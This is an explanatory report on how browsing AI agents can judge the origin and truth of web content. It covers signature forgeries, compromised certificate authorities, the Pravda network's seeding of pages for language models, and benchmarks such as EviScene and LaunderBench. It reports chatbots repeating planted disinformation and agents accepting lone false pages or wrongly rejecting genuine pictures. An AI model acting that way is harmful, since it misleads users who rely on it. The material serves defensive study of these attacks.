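In October, Buchanan produced a picture of the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August with a trusted timestamp from hours before the draw (*How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, 2026). The trick relied on the excluded bytes described among the design flaws, and the timestamp authority had done nothing wrong. Buchanan points out that anyone can see the picture has been edited, but that would not help an agent that reads only the manifest.

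Horshack and Buchanan were both trying to expose weaknesses and chose pictures that would fool nobody. Their demonstrations prove that such forgeries can be made with few resources, but they are not evidence that criminals or governments have used them.

### When the certificate authority fails

A compromised certificate authority affects every name it could vouch for, whereas a compromised camera affects only the pictures that one device or model signs. The best-known precedent is DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that browsers trusted in 2011. Intruders broke into its systems that summer and issued themselves more than 500 certificates, including one on 10 July that covered Google's websites. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated for the Dutch government, found that the interception had probably affected connections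 from about 300,000 internet addresses.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, revoked some certificates and told nobody outside the company. A user in Iran exposed the forgery in late August by asking on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome. Google had built a list of its own genuine keys into Chrome, so the browser could check the certificate without relying on DigiNotar. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after it was issued. Browsers dropped the company from their trust lists, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

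A newer failure is stranger and matters more to browsing agents. On 17 October 2026, a researcher told the main browser makers that anyone could work out the private keys behind eight certificates of eMudhra, an Indian authority. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, explains how. With this kind of cryptography, the private key is a number d, and the public key is

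Q = d × G

where G is a fixed point on a curve that everyone uses, and d × G means adding G to itself d times by the curve's own arithmetic. Going from Q back to d is impractical if d is a random number of 384 bits. In eMudhra's certificates, every d was below 256. One of them was 4. To find it, an attacker computes 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on, and stops when the answer matches the certificate. Helme recovered all eight keys on a laptop in under a second.

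Apart from their small keys, the certificates looked normal, so they passed routine format checks. It is unclear why the keys were so small. In *Compromised TLS Certificates*, Schneier (2026) quotes one engineer who guesses that example code ended up in production.

The certificates dated from April 2025, so the keys had been open to anyone for about 17 months. Chrome blocked them on the evening of the report and Firefox a few hours later. Mozilla made the problem public on 20 October. Two days later, eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the global web certificate business.

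Helme thinks people using up-to-date browsers are probably safe. Browsers such as Chrome require certificates to appear in public logs (a system called Certificate Transparency), and no website certificate signed with the affected keys ever appeared in one. But most software that fetches web pages isn't a browser. Programs written in Python, Java, Go or Node, and the download tool curl, usually trust a list of authorities stored on disk. By default, they don't check the logs or whether a certificate has been revoked, so they can still accept the certificates eMudhra withdrew until someone updates the list. *eMudhra's certificate blunder leaves enterprises with a lot of cleanup* (Branscombe, 2026) makes the same point about company systems in general.

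A browsing agent's fetch tool is often this kind of software. An agent could therefore have weaker assurance of a page's origin than its user would have by opening the same address in Chrome, even though both connections use HTTPS. The attacker also has to intercept traffic between the agent and the website, which is harder when the agent runs in a large data centre than on a laptop in a country whose government intercepts traffic. Nobody has reported a forged page that used these keys. The logs can't rule one out, because a forger who targeted only non-browser software would have had no reason to log anything.

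### How many credentials survive publication

An agent will encounter missing signatures far more often than forged ones. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a Content Credentials manifest to eight social platforms. None kept the manifest, and only one told users the video wasn't real.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined how platforms were complying with the European Union's AI Act. In this September study, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled 61% of the uploaded files that carried standard signals of AI origin. The platforms also commonly stripped those signals after upload.

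The two tests measure different things, so the second doesn't show that platforms have improved on zero. A platform can read a manifest, show a label and throw the manifest away. The agent then has the platform's label instead of a signature it could have checked itself.

A labelling rate of 61% also limits what an agent can infer from a missing label. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated, all of those carry the standard signals, and the platform never labels a real photograph by mistake. An unlabelled picture then has a 28% chance of being AI-generated. If only half of the AI pictures carry the signals, the chance is 41%, not far below the starting 50%. Anyone who wants to deceive will use a generator that leaves no signals or will remove them, so a missing label is even weaker evidence for the pictures that matter most.

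Many photographs lose their credentials before they reach a platform. In *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) recount how an engineer from a North American newsroom described trying to adopt C2PA, at a June workshop for journalists and technologists. The software that received incoming photographs stripped the manifests until the newsroom persuaded the vendor to fix it. After the fix, the content management system removed them before publication.

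Broadcasters have more steps to get through. According to Kodera's Japanese-language report on a media provenance summit in Tokyo (2026), Adobe Premiere supports the standard but specialist news-editing tools do not, and broadcasters' archives, video servers and encoders would also need to support it. Camera support has moved faster, and a growing share of the photographs that reach broadcasters have credentials. The report lists five tasks for a broadcaster, including auditing what its content system keeps and measuring how many credentials survive the workflow.

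An agent needs that survival rate to estimate a, the share of genuine items that arrive signed. If a newspaper's content system deletes every manifest, a is zero even on the newspaper's own site. An agent that expected signatures because the newspaper has a signing policy would then treat all the newspaper's pictures as suspect.

Some outlets don't want credentials. One participant at the workshop said their organisation had declined to take part because its credibility comes from its brand, and another badge might weaken that. This argument is sound for people who read the outlet's own site, where HTTPS already establishes who published the page, but weak for copies elsewhere, where anyone can put the outlet's name on a picture.

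Safety is another reason to leave credentials out. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that news organisations give photographers in hostile places cameras without the standard, for fear that somebody could use the metadata to track them. The result is that "the most dangerous reporting arrives looking the least verified." An agent that marked down every unsigned war photograph would mark down some of the best-sourced ones and some of those taken at the greatest risk.

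### Institutions that vouched for the wrong thing

With so few signatures available, people and agents mostly rely on an institution's word. Schellmann and Kshirsagar also describe an episode from July 2026 that shows why this is hard to avoid. A fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral, and detection tools eventually identified it by a watermark its generator had embedded. A few days later, McConnell's office released a genuine photograph to end the speculation. Some tools found no trace of AI and others gave a low probability that the picture was AI-generated, but none could prove it was real. Anyone who believed it had to rely on the office that released it, which had an obvious interest in having it accepted as real.

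Such reliance usually works, but it failed on 10 March 2024, when Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children, amid rumours about her health after an operation. Associated Press, Reuters, AFP and Getty Images all distributed it. That evening they told their customers to stop using it because they had found signs of editing, such as a misaligned sleeve on Princess Charlotte's cardigan. The princess apologised the next day and said she sometimes experimented with editing. AFP's global news director later said the palace was no longer a trusted source.

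The agencies had vouched for a picture they hadn't checked closely enough. They also corrected it within a day, publicly and under their own names, which is why an institution's word is worth more than an anonymous account's. For an agent, the more useful lesson is that agreement between institutions is weak evidence when they share a source. Four respected organisations carried the picture on Sunday afternoon, but all four got it from the palace, and their agreement added little to the palace's word until somebody looked at the sleeve.

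The BBC made a similar error in signed content when it first used Content Credentials. In March 2024, its fact-checking team, BBC Verify, began publishing credentials showing how it had verified pictures and videos. Outside analysts then showed that one featured video, about gang violence in Haiti, contained old gunfire audio dubbed over the footage. The BBC issued a correction on 28 March, 24 days after the feature's launch, and muted the passage. Better cryptography would not have prevented the error, because the BBC had in fact published the video and believed it was genuine.

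### A stolen account and a genuine one

In those cases the institution itself was speaking, but an intruder can also speak in its name. At 4:11 in the afternoon on 9 January 2024, an intruder used the official X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to announce, falsely, that the regulator had approved funds that hold bitcoin directly. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 within minutes, and fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC corrected the record.

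The SEC later said the intruder had taken over the phone number linked to the account and used it to reset the password. Two-factor authentication would have made this harder, but X had switched it off the previous July at the request of SEC staff. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, denied the announcement from his own account about 15 minutes after it appeared.

The correction took fifteen minutes, the fastest of any case here, but that was still too slow for anyone trading on the news. An agent with permission to buy and sell would have found a real account, a real badge and a claim that the SEC had the authority to make, but no approval order on the SEC's own website. Requiring confirmation through a second channel that the stolen login didn't control would have stopped the agent from trading on the claim.

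The SEC approved the funds the next day. Like the forged letter from Dharmendra Pradhan, the false announcement described something that was about to happen, which is probably why so many people believed it. An agent that checked only whether the claim was plausible would have found no reason to doubt it.

In the most recent institutional failure, the institution itself deliberately published an altered image. On 22 January 2026, the White House posted a photograph of a civil rights lawyer in tears. Federal agents had arrested her after a protest at a church in Minnesota. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted the same photograph earlier that day, and in her version the woman looked composed. Reporters compared the two and saw that someone had altered the White House's copy. The White House did not correct it, and a spokesman answered criticism by writing that "the memes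 will continue".

The altered photograph would have passed every check on origin. The account was genuine, the White House stood by the post, and if it had signed the file, the signature would have been valid. People discovered the alteration within hours, but only because another part of the government had published the original. Without Noem's post, the altered version might have been the only photograph of the arrest.

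An agent can draw the fairly narrow conclusion that r should drop, perhaps a long way, for the White House's pictures of its opponents. For claims about what the president has ordered, r stays high because the White House is still the right source. The standing rule from the software experiments supports the same conclusion, since the White House is not the final authority on how an arrested woman's face looked.

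The four institutional failures differ in what would have helped:

| Case | Was the named institution really speaking? | Time to a correction | What would have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Royal photograph** | Yes | Under a day | Inspecting the picture before distribution |
| **BBC video from Haiti** | Yes | Up to 24 days | Checking the sound separately from the pictures |
| **SEC account** | No | About 15 minutes | A second official channel |
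| **White House photograph** | Yes | No correction | The original from another source |

A signature made with a key stored separately from the social media login might have exposed the SEC post, but it would not have helped with the other three unless the signer had honestly recorded the edits.

### Borrowed and manufactured reputations

Reputation fails because it belongs to a name, and names are easy to copy. In September 2022, the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab described a Russian operation it called Doppelganger. Since at least May, the operation had published articles on clones of at least 17 real news sites, including *Der Spiegel*, *Bild* and *The Guardian*. Each clone copied the outlet's design, and many of its links led to the real site, but its address was slightly different, for example ending in .ltd instead of .de.

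Researchers and journalists took about four months to expose the operation, and it continued after they did. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 of its domains, including imitations of *Le Monde* and the *Washington Post*.

A cloned news site fools people because its layout is convincing and its address is easy to miss. An agent that receives extracted text never sees the layout, and its software can compare the address with a list of each outlet's real domains. Agents should therefore resist clones better than people do, which is true of few other deceptions. They lose this advantage if the software passes the model only the text, with the outlet's name in the headline, or if nobody has made the list.

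A different approach is to build many sites and hope that machines will treat quantity as reputation. The most studied example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are awkward to use and get few visitors, so the nonprofit suspected that they were meant for web crawlers and the language models trained on the text that crawlers collect.

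Two audits from 2025 reached different results on how well this works. In March, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time. In August, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found that four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%.

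Part of the difference comes from NewsGuard's questions, which covered only claims that the network was already spreading. NewsGuard asked about each claim as a neutral user, as someone who already believed it, and as someone trying to produce propaganda. An ordinary user would rarely ask in the last way. The Harvard researchers also doubted that the network had corrupted the models. They thought chatbots cited its sites mainly on subjects that reliable sources had written little about, known as data voids.

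Most users would probably have encountered a rate closer to the lower figure. That figure may understate the risk for an agent researching an obscure claim, because the network may supply most of the pages it finds. The data-void explanation also fits the experiments with planted pages, in which agents did worst when the false page was the only one that answered the question directly. Both audits tested models that are now more than a year old, so neither rate should be applied to current models.

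### What AI search engines cite

Whether such networks reach users depends partly on which sites AI search engines choose. In the largest comparison, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to ordinary Google and Bing. Most of the queries came from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025, and from related questions that Google suggested.

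The AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, compared with 10.3 on a first page of ordinary search results. Grok cited no sources in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. In the whole study, 37% of domains appeared only in AI answers.

The researchers conclude that AI engines other than ChatGPT favour less popular sites. Their own figures give a more mixed picture:

| Search engine | Median popularity rank of cited sites (1 is the most visited) | Cited domains flagged as malicious |
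|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 713 | 0.32% |
| **Google** | 746 | 0.23% |
| **Perplexity** | 1,362 | 0.23% |
| **Google AI Mode** | 1,809 | 0.25% |
| **Bing** | 2,412 | 0.42% |
| **Grok** | 2,507 | 0.34% |
| **Gemini** | 3,805 | 0.26% |
| **Copilot** | 3,912 | 0.34% |

By this measure, five of the six AI engines cite less popular sites than Google does, but only three cite less popular sites than Bing does. Even a median rank of 3,912 corresponds to a well-visited website. The last column contains no evidence that AI engines filter out dangerous sites better than ordinary search does, though users see fewer of these sites because AI engines cite fewer pages.

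The study's results on credibility are harder to use because they show little about whether an engine can distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one. The researchers used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to score news and reference sites from −10 to 10. Gemini came last and Bing first. But Wikipedia, with a score of −0.9, made up 32% of all rated citations and 41% of Gemini's, so Gemini's position largely reflects how often it cites Wikipedia. Bing's lead came mainly from bing.com and cambridge.org, which together made up 37% of its rated citations.

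More encouragingly for institutional trust, ChatGPT cited Reuters and Associated Press noticeably more often than Google or Bing did, while the two search engines leaned towards opinion sites and broadcasters such as CNN. An agent that gets a story from the news agency that wrote it, rather than from an outlet that copied it, has to trust fewer intermediaries.

The researchers also found that the pages AI engines cite were easier to read, by almost four school grades on a standard formula, and had slightly more structured code. In a model of which domains would appear only in AI answers, the strongest predictors were low popularity and many outgoing links. Zhang, Ye and colleagues suggest that the links may reflect richer context. But someone could also have added them to make a site look well-sourced, because plain prose, tidy code and many links take almost no effort to produce.

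However, the differences are small, and the study can't show that any of these features causes a citation. It covers only the citations users saw, not the pages the engines read and rejected. The data also come from the engines of summer 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, and their successors may well choose sources differently.

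## Rules for signals that agree, conflict or are missing

A trust policy is an agent's rule for deciding whether to believe a page, check further or refuse. There are four serious candidates: trust known institutions first, require a signature, use signatures only to establish who is speaking and then go by that speaker's record, or look for independent confirmation in proportion to the stakes. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing these policies on a browsing agent. Researchers have tested some of the parts, as noted in the text, but the advice on combining them is inference.

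### Trusting known institutions first

The best argument for this policy is that it covers most of what an agent reads. Few pages carry signatures, but when an agent fetches a page from a ministry's own domain, the domain identifies the publisher. Institutions also publicly correct their mistakes, as news agencies did when they withdrew the Princess of Wales's photograph within hours.

Publishers can make the policy easier to apply by using Trust.txt, one of the proposals in the W3C workshops. It is a plain text file on a publisher's own domain that lists the publisher's memberships, owner and social media accounts. An agent's software could read the file to check whether an X account belongs to the newspaper it names, so the model doesn't have to guess from the handle. But a publisher can write anything in its own file. If an invented research institute lists itself as a member of a real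 association, the agent should believe this only if the association's file also lists the institute.

The policy works badly when the institution has an interest in the claim, as the White House did in its picture of an arrested lawyer. It also gives an unknown eyewitness no way to be believed. And models defer to an institution's name even when nobody has verified it, so the agent's software has to check the channel first.

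### Requiring a signature

Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, argues for "authenticated inputs for all decisions of consequence", especially decisions made by AI systems. He is chief communications officer of Truepic, which sells authentication technology. He writes that AI systems already influence decisions from insurance claims to drone strikes, and that detection won't protect them because fraudsters can use image generators that leave no marks, or can make simple edits without AI. He cites a survey in which 99% of insurers had come across manipulated or AI-altered documents, but only 32% felt very confident of detecting deepfakes. He concedes that authentication is not a complete solution and will take time to spread.

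Insurance is a good example for his case. An insurer can tell customers to photograph damage with an app that signs pictures, and can refuse other pictures without turning away many honest claims, because the claimant can supply the signature. A browsing agent usually can't ask anything of the person who filmed a riot, so requiring signatures suits closed settings much better than the open web.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses, where Ibrahim most wants signatures. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because he treats a signature as a minimum requirement and they warn mainly against treating it as sufficient. An insurer could require a signed picture and still send an assessor. Golaszewski and colleagues also want C2PA combined with services for reputation, fact-checking and finding the original source, which is close to the two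 policies discussed below.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that supports people who film abuses, objects to requiring provenance. In *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025), it argues that a large share of online content will never have verifiable provenance, because it is older than the technology, was made with open-source tools, or comes from people who can't use the technology safely. It warns that courts could dismiss evidence of human rights violations for lacking cryptographic metadata, and that one journalist's picture could be trusted over another's only because of the tools each had. It advises against automatically discrediting content without provenance or automatically trusting content that has it.

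In October 2026, Government Communications, part of the UK's Cabinet Office, announced in *Content Credentials: how we're helping you spot trusted government content* that it would attach credentials to some of its own digital content in a trial lasting a few weeks. The credentials would let journalists and the public check that an item came from government and had not been misleadingly altered. During such a trial, an agent should count a valid government signature as evidence of origin but draw no conclusion from a missing one. It should also choose its validator carefully, because Adobe's Inspect tool, which the announcement recommends, accepted a revoked Nikon certificate in Golaszewski and colleagues' tests.

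An agent that requires a valid signature rejects every genuine item that lacks one. If 500 genuine items reach the agent and 5% have a valid signature, it accepts 25 and rejects 475. If 90% have one, it still rejects 50. In return, it keeps out nearly all fakes, as long as forgers rarely obtain valid signatures.

The agent would reject many fewer genuine items if it accepted either a signature or a copy on the issuing institution's own website. Suppose half of the 500 genuine items are on that website, with signed and unsigned items equally likely to be there. The agent then rejects about 238 genuine items if 5% are signed, and 25 if 90% are signed. Accepting website copies lets in few fakes if forgers rarely get onto the institution's site.

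These counts understate the harm in one respect, because the rejected items are not a random sample. They include old photographs, files with expired certificates, and pictures by people whom metadata could endanger. An agent that rejected 10% of genuine items overall could reject nearly everything from a particular war.

The share of signed items may rise. According to Young and colleagues, a California law will require large platforms to keep standard provenance data from January 2027 where technically feasible, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer such data from 2028. They also mention proposed bills that would make state agencies sign everything they publish. If one passed and the agencies complied, an unsigned picture under an agency's name would become suspicious, at least on routes that preserve signatures.

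### Settling who is speaking, then using their record

Under this policy, a signature answers only the question of origin, and the agent then asks how often that source is right about that subject. The theory points this way, and so does an experiment on messages between AI agents. In *PCM* (2026), the researchers sent 712 false messages under different rules:

| What the receiver checked | False messages accepted |
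|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 712 |
| **The sender's signature** | 643 |
| **Evidence attached to the claim** | 10 |

Checking signatures did so little because a lying sender can sign its own lie. Under the third rule, the receiver also let through 76 false messages marked as unproven. The rule did little harm to honest senders. The receiver could confirm 76 of their 78 claims, and the other two failed because a web page was missing. All ten accepted lies relied on outdated evidence. A browsing agent that uses stored copies of pages could make the same mistake.

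The *PCM* experiment supports the claim that signatures alone are not enough. It doesn't show that checking evidence would work as well on the web, where claims rarely come with evidence that a program can check.

The main difficulty with this policy is getting the records, since many sources have none. For a source without a record, the agent can start from how reliable that type of source usually is. Some models also identify the source with the better record but don't use that record, so the agent's software would have to do the calculation or state the rule explicitly.

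Privacy is also a problem. WITNESS wants provenance data to show how a picture was made, not who made it. That protects the photographer but leaves the agent with no track record to check. A photographer could build one by signing every picture with the same anonymous key, but a hostile government could use the key to link the pictures. WITNESS has since published a report on the surveillance risks of Content Credentials. News organisations and ministries can name themselves safely, so the policy suits them better than it suits individual witnesses.

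### Seeking more confirmation when more is at stake

The first three policies don't say how sure an agent must be. That depends on what the agent is about to do. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, G the gain from acting on it if it is true, and L the loss from acting on it if it is false. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which gives the threshold:

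p > L / (L + G)

If a mistake does four times as much harm as a success does good, the agent needs to be more than 80% sure before acting. If it does 99 times as much, the agent needs to be more than 99% sure. The signed claim from a reliable source in the earlier worked example had a probability of 89%, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. To reach 99%, the agent would need further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio between 12 and 13. One editor who checks each story by phone, with a ratio of 4, would raise the probability to about 97%. A second such editor, checking independently, would raise it to just over 99%.

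*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* reaches a similar conclusion without arithmetic. A weak signal may justify a closer look at a picture, but publicly naming someone as the picture's maker needs the strongest corroboration, because a false accusation is hard to undo. The review also recommends grouping signals that share an issuer, training data or a vulnerability, and counting each group once.

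Confirmation from other sources may not exist in the first hours after an event. An attacker can also fake it, as the experiments with planted pages showed, so the agent has to check that its sources are independent rather than just count them. It can stop searching when nothing it is likely to find would change what it does.

An agent can use all four policies in sequence. Its software first establishes who issued the item, through a signature or the institution's own site. The agent then estimates how reliable that source is on the subject and compares the resulting probability with the threshold for its task. If the probability is too low, it looks for independent confirmation. It insists on a signature only when the person presenting the evidence could reasonably supply one.

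### When people dismiss real evidence as fake

An agent that rejects evidence too readily helps anyone who wants to deny something true. In 2019, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". Once people know that recordings can be faked, someone caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake.

In a Greek-language Techblog article on the liar's dividend, Vlachakis (2026) reports that Tesla's lawyers argued in 2023 that videos of Elon Musk speaking on stage in 2016 might be deepfakes because famous people are often targets. The videos had been on YouTube for years. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

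The doubt can also come from the public. During the 2026 war with Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to disprove rumours that he was dead. The video was genuine, but many viewers called it AI-generated, and one detection tool scored it as 96.9% AI, though other detectors disagreed. An agent that relied on the first tool would have supported the rumour with a precise-looking score. Detectors have particular trouble with re-digitised images, such as photographs of a screen. One of the better detectors in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* was 89.6% accurate across a whole benchmark but only 64.3% accurate on these images.

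A denial can be too vague to test. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he didn't say which images he meant. Real and fabricated pictures of a riot can circulate together, so a statement like this gives an agent almost no reason to think any particular picture is less likely to be real.

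Calling a real scandal misinformation sometimes works on voters. Vlachakis cites the largest study, in which Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022. Politicians who used this tactic kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. It worked mainly against scandals reported in text and mostly failed when there was video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was cheap to make, so video may offer less protection now.

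Wider signing affects the dividend in two ways. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate how believable a political recording is if it has no signature but has passed a detector:

P(genuine) = (1 − π)(1 − a)(1 − e) / [(1 − π)(1 − a)(1 − e) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of recordings that are synthetic, a is the share of genuine ones with signatures, s is the share of synthetic recordings that the detector catches, and e is the share of genuine ones that it wrongly flags. If 30% of recordings are synthetic and e is 5%, the formula gives:

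| Genuine recordings with signatures | Detector catches 70% of fakes | Detector catches 90% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 88% | 96% |
| **Half** | 79% | 92% |
| **90%** | 42% | 69% |

Wider use of signing makes signed recordings harder to deny and genuine unsigned ones easier to deny. The result depends on how common fakes are. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* that half of widely viewed online content is fake. If half of political recordings were synthetic, the bottom right figure would fall from 69% to 49%.

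Darapaneni and colleagues treat the falling credibility of unsigned recordings as a penalty for not signing, and expect campaigns to respond by signing whatever they want people to believe. That seems right for a campaign's own videos. But damaging recordings often come from a bystander, a junior employee or a victim. If such a recording is unsigned, the witness is less likely to be believed, which benefits the person they recorded. The model also assumes that nobody can forge a signature, which the Nikon and Android demonstrations contradict, and that voters update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, which the authors themselves doubt.

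An agent can limit the liar's dividend by weighing a denial by its likelihood ratio. Suppose a politician would deny every fake recording of a damaging remark and 90% of the genuine ones. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers a 50% belief that the recording is genuine to about 47%. An admission would be much stronger evidence, because people rarely confess to things they didn't do. A denial deserves more weight if it identifies the file and gives something to check, such as the original clip or proof that the politician was elsewhere.

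### What to do in each case

The responses below are inferences. The last column gives the closest thing that researchers have tested.

| Case | Recommended response | Reason | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted signer on its own subject** | Believe it and name the source; use a second channel before a costly action | The signature settles the origin, and the signer is entitled to make the claim | Models accept signed claims about rivals, so the "own subject" condition matters |
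| **Valid signature from an unknown key** | Treat the issuer as unknown; at most, link the item to others with the same key | Anyone can create a key and give it any name | No direct test on browsing agents |
| **Broken or revoked signature** | Find out why it failed, stop counting it as proof of origin, and look for the original | Recompression, expiry, tampering and key theft can all cause a failure | Validators disagree about the same file |
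| **Unsigned page on the institution's own site** | Accept the origin, then apply the institution's record on the subject | HTTPS has already authenticated the site | Models give weight to institutions' names, even unchecked ones |
| **Signed file that the named institution disowns** | Suspend belief in the origin, report the dispute, and look for independent evidence | Someone may have stolen the key, or the institution may regret the file | No direct test |
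| **Signature and watermark in conflict** | Report the conflict and look for an earlier version | At least one signal is wrong or incomplete | A joint check can find such conflicts in AI images |
| **No signals at all** | Judge the claim on other evidence; count the absence only if this source's signatures normally reach the agent | Most genuine items have no signature | Agents often accept a lone unsupported page |

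The row on broken signatures covers several situations that an agent should distinguish. Nemecek and colleagues note that recompression alone can cause a mismatch between manifest and file, so a mismatch in a copy from a social platform is weak evidence of tampering. A mismatch in the version that the signer published is more worrying.

Revoking a key doesn't discredit everything its owner signed with it. If a key was stolen in August, the thief could not have used it in June, so the agent can still give some weight to a signature that an honest timestamp places before the theft. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* makes a similar distinction among missing credentials, which may never have existed, may have been lost on the way, or may no longer be valid. If a validator reports all three cases as "no credential", the agent loses information it needs.

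Disowned files are the hardest case. The agent should first confirm that the denial comes from the institution, since a forger can fake a denial as easily as a document. It should then check whether the institution revokes the certificate. An institution whose key has been stolen has a strong reason to do so, because every new forgery harms it. But revoking also has a drawback for the institution, because honest files signed under the same certificate lose their support. If an institution disowns one embarrassing file and keeps using the same key, its denial is much weaker evidence of theft.

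When a signature and a watermark conflict, the agent shouldn't just pick the one with the higher score, because a valid signature and a 99% watermark reading are evidence of different things. The agent can say that the file's record describes a human edit while its pixels carry an AI mark, and that it doesn't know which is right.

### Had the minister resigned?

The Pradhan case shows how the answer changes with the evidence. The facts are from July 2026, but nobody has tested an agent on them under this policy.

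On 23 July, the agent would find an image of a resignation letter and many reposts of it. It should proceed as follows:

1. Separate the two questions, which are whether Pradhan has resigned and whether the letter is genuine.
2. Group the reposts. They all show the same image, so they count as one report from an unknown source.
3. Ask who could settle the matter. Pradhan can say that he has offered to resign, and the president's office can say that the president has accepted.
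4. Fetch live pages from those sources, not stored copies. On 23 July, neither had announced a resignation.
5. Look for anyone who has examined the letter. A news site had described it as fake the day before.

The lack of an official announcement in step 4 is also evidence. Suppose the protests made a resignation 10% likely beforehand, and that if he had resigned, there was an 80% chance of an announcement by then. Finding none lowers the probability that he resigned to about 2%. The agent should answer that it has found no sign of a resignation as of that day and that the letter appears to be a forgery. It shouldn't add that he will stay in office, because a forged letter is not evidence of that.

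On 25 July, Pradhan wrote on X that his resignation letter was with the prime minister. Before relying on the post, the agent should confirm that the account is his, for instance through a link from the ministry's website. The post would then show that he had offered to resign, but not that he had left office. The agent should next search for the president's communiqué. If it found none, it should report that the resignation awaited acceptance, which is more precise than "he may have resigned".

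By 27 July, the communiqué was on the president's own site, and the agent could stop checking. The AFP report agreed, but the answer didn't depend on it. The agent also didn't need to decide whether the video was real, because the president's announcement would stand even if the video was fake. If the user asked about the video, the agent could cite the fact-check that showed it was fake.

Suppose the user had also told the agent to alert the company's clients as soon as the minister resigned:

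| When | Answer to the question | Should it send the alert? |
|---|---|---|
| **23 July** | No sign of a resignation; the letter appears to be forged | No |
| **25 July, with only the post on X** | He says he has offered to resign; no acceptance found | Only if the alert says exactly that |
| **27 July** | Yes, and the president has accepted | Yes |

The agent would need stronger evidence if the instruction were to make a large trade. It should not act on the X post alone, even from a confirmed account, because an intruder could control the account, as happened to the SEC. It should wait for the communiqué or ask the user. If the president's site were down on 27 July, the AFP report would be enough for an answer that named AFP as the source, but the agent should still not make the trade.

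Signatures would have helped only in limited cases. A signature on the president's communiqué would mainly have helped an agent that found a copy somewhere other than the official site. The forged letter had no signature to check, and the lack of one would have been suspicious only if Pradhan's office already routinely signed its letters.

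## How to test an agent's trust policy

An agent can score well on questions with known answers by believing famous names that happen to be right, so counting correct answers under each of the four policies isn't enough to compare them. If a test contains 100 claims from well-known institutions and 95 are true, an agent that trusts the name alone will score 95%, even though anyone who copies a letterhead can fool it.

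An uneven mix of true and false items can also hide a bad policy. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web to decide whether the situation shown in a picture is real. Its test set has 377 supported pictures and 1,150 refuted ones, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be right 75% of the time. GPT-5.5 was also right about 75% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 79%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly rejected 70% of the supported pictures, compared with 16% for GPT-5.5. *EviScene* therefore averages the accuracy on the two kinds of picture, which gives 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 78% for GPT-5.5.

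The study also checked whether the agents had good grounds for their verdicts. When GPT-5.5 judged the pictures without searching, its average accuracy was 76%, but it gave sufficient evidence only 4% of the time. With search, its accuracy rose by two points, and it gave sufficient evidence 50% of the time.

### One claim in thirty versions

A better test would keep a claim the same and change what surrounds it. Suppose an agent finds a photograph of a notice, under the name of an invented water authority, about the closure of the Eastgate reservoir. The user wants to know whether the reservoir is closed. The tester leaves the notice's wording alone and varies three things separately:

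- **Signature:** valid and trusted, valid but from an unknown signer, broken, revoked, or absent.
- **Institution:** a reliable authority, an unreliable one, or a forger using the reliable one's name.
- **Truth:** whether the reservoir is in fact closed in the invented world.

This gives 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 versions. "Trusted" here means that a recognised certificate names the authority, so a forger would need a stolen key or a certificate obtained by fraud. To vary the truth, the tester changes the hidden facts and the other pages that report them, but not the notice.

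*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) shows why the wording has to stay fixed. The researchers gave 12 models sets of pages that repeated an invented claim, all traceable to one weak source. Claude Haiku 4.5 presented the claim as established in only 2% of cases, which looks like careful tracing of sources. The researchers then wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which pages cited which. Haiku accepted 68 of 100 claims that had a single origin and 75 of 100 that had two independent origins, so it had mostly been reacting to signs of weakness in the original source's text. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of the single-origin claims and 93 of those with two origins, so it was using the citations.

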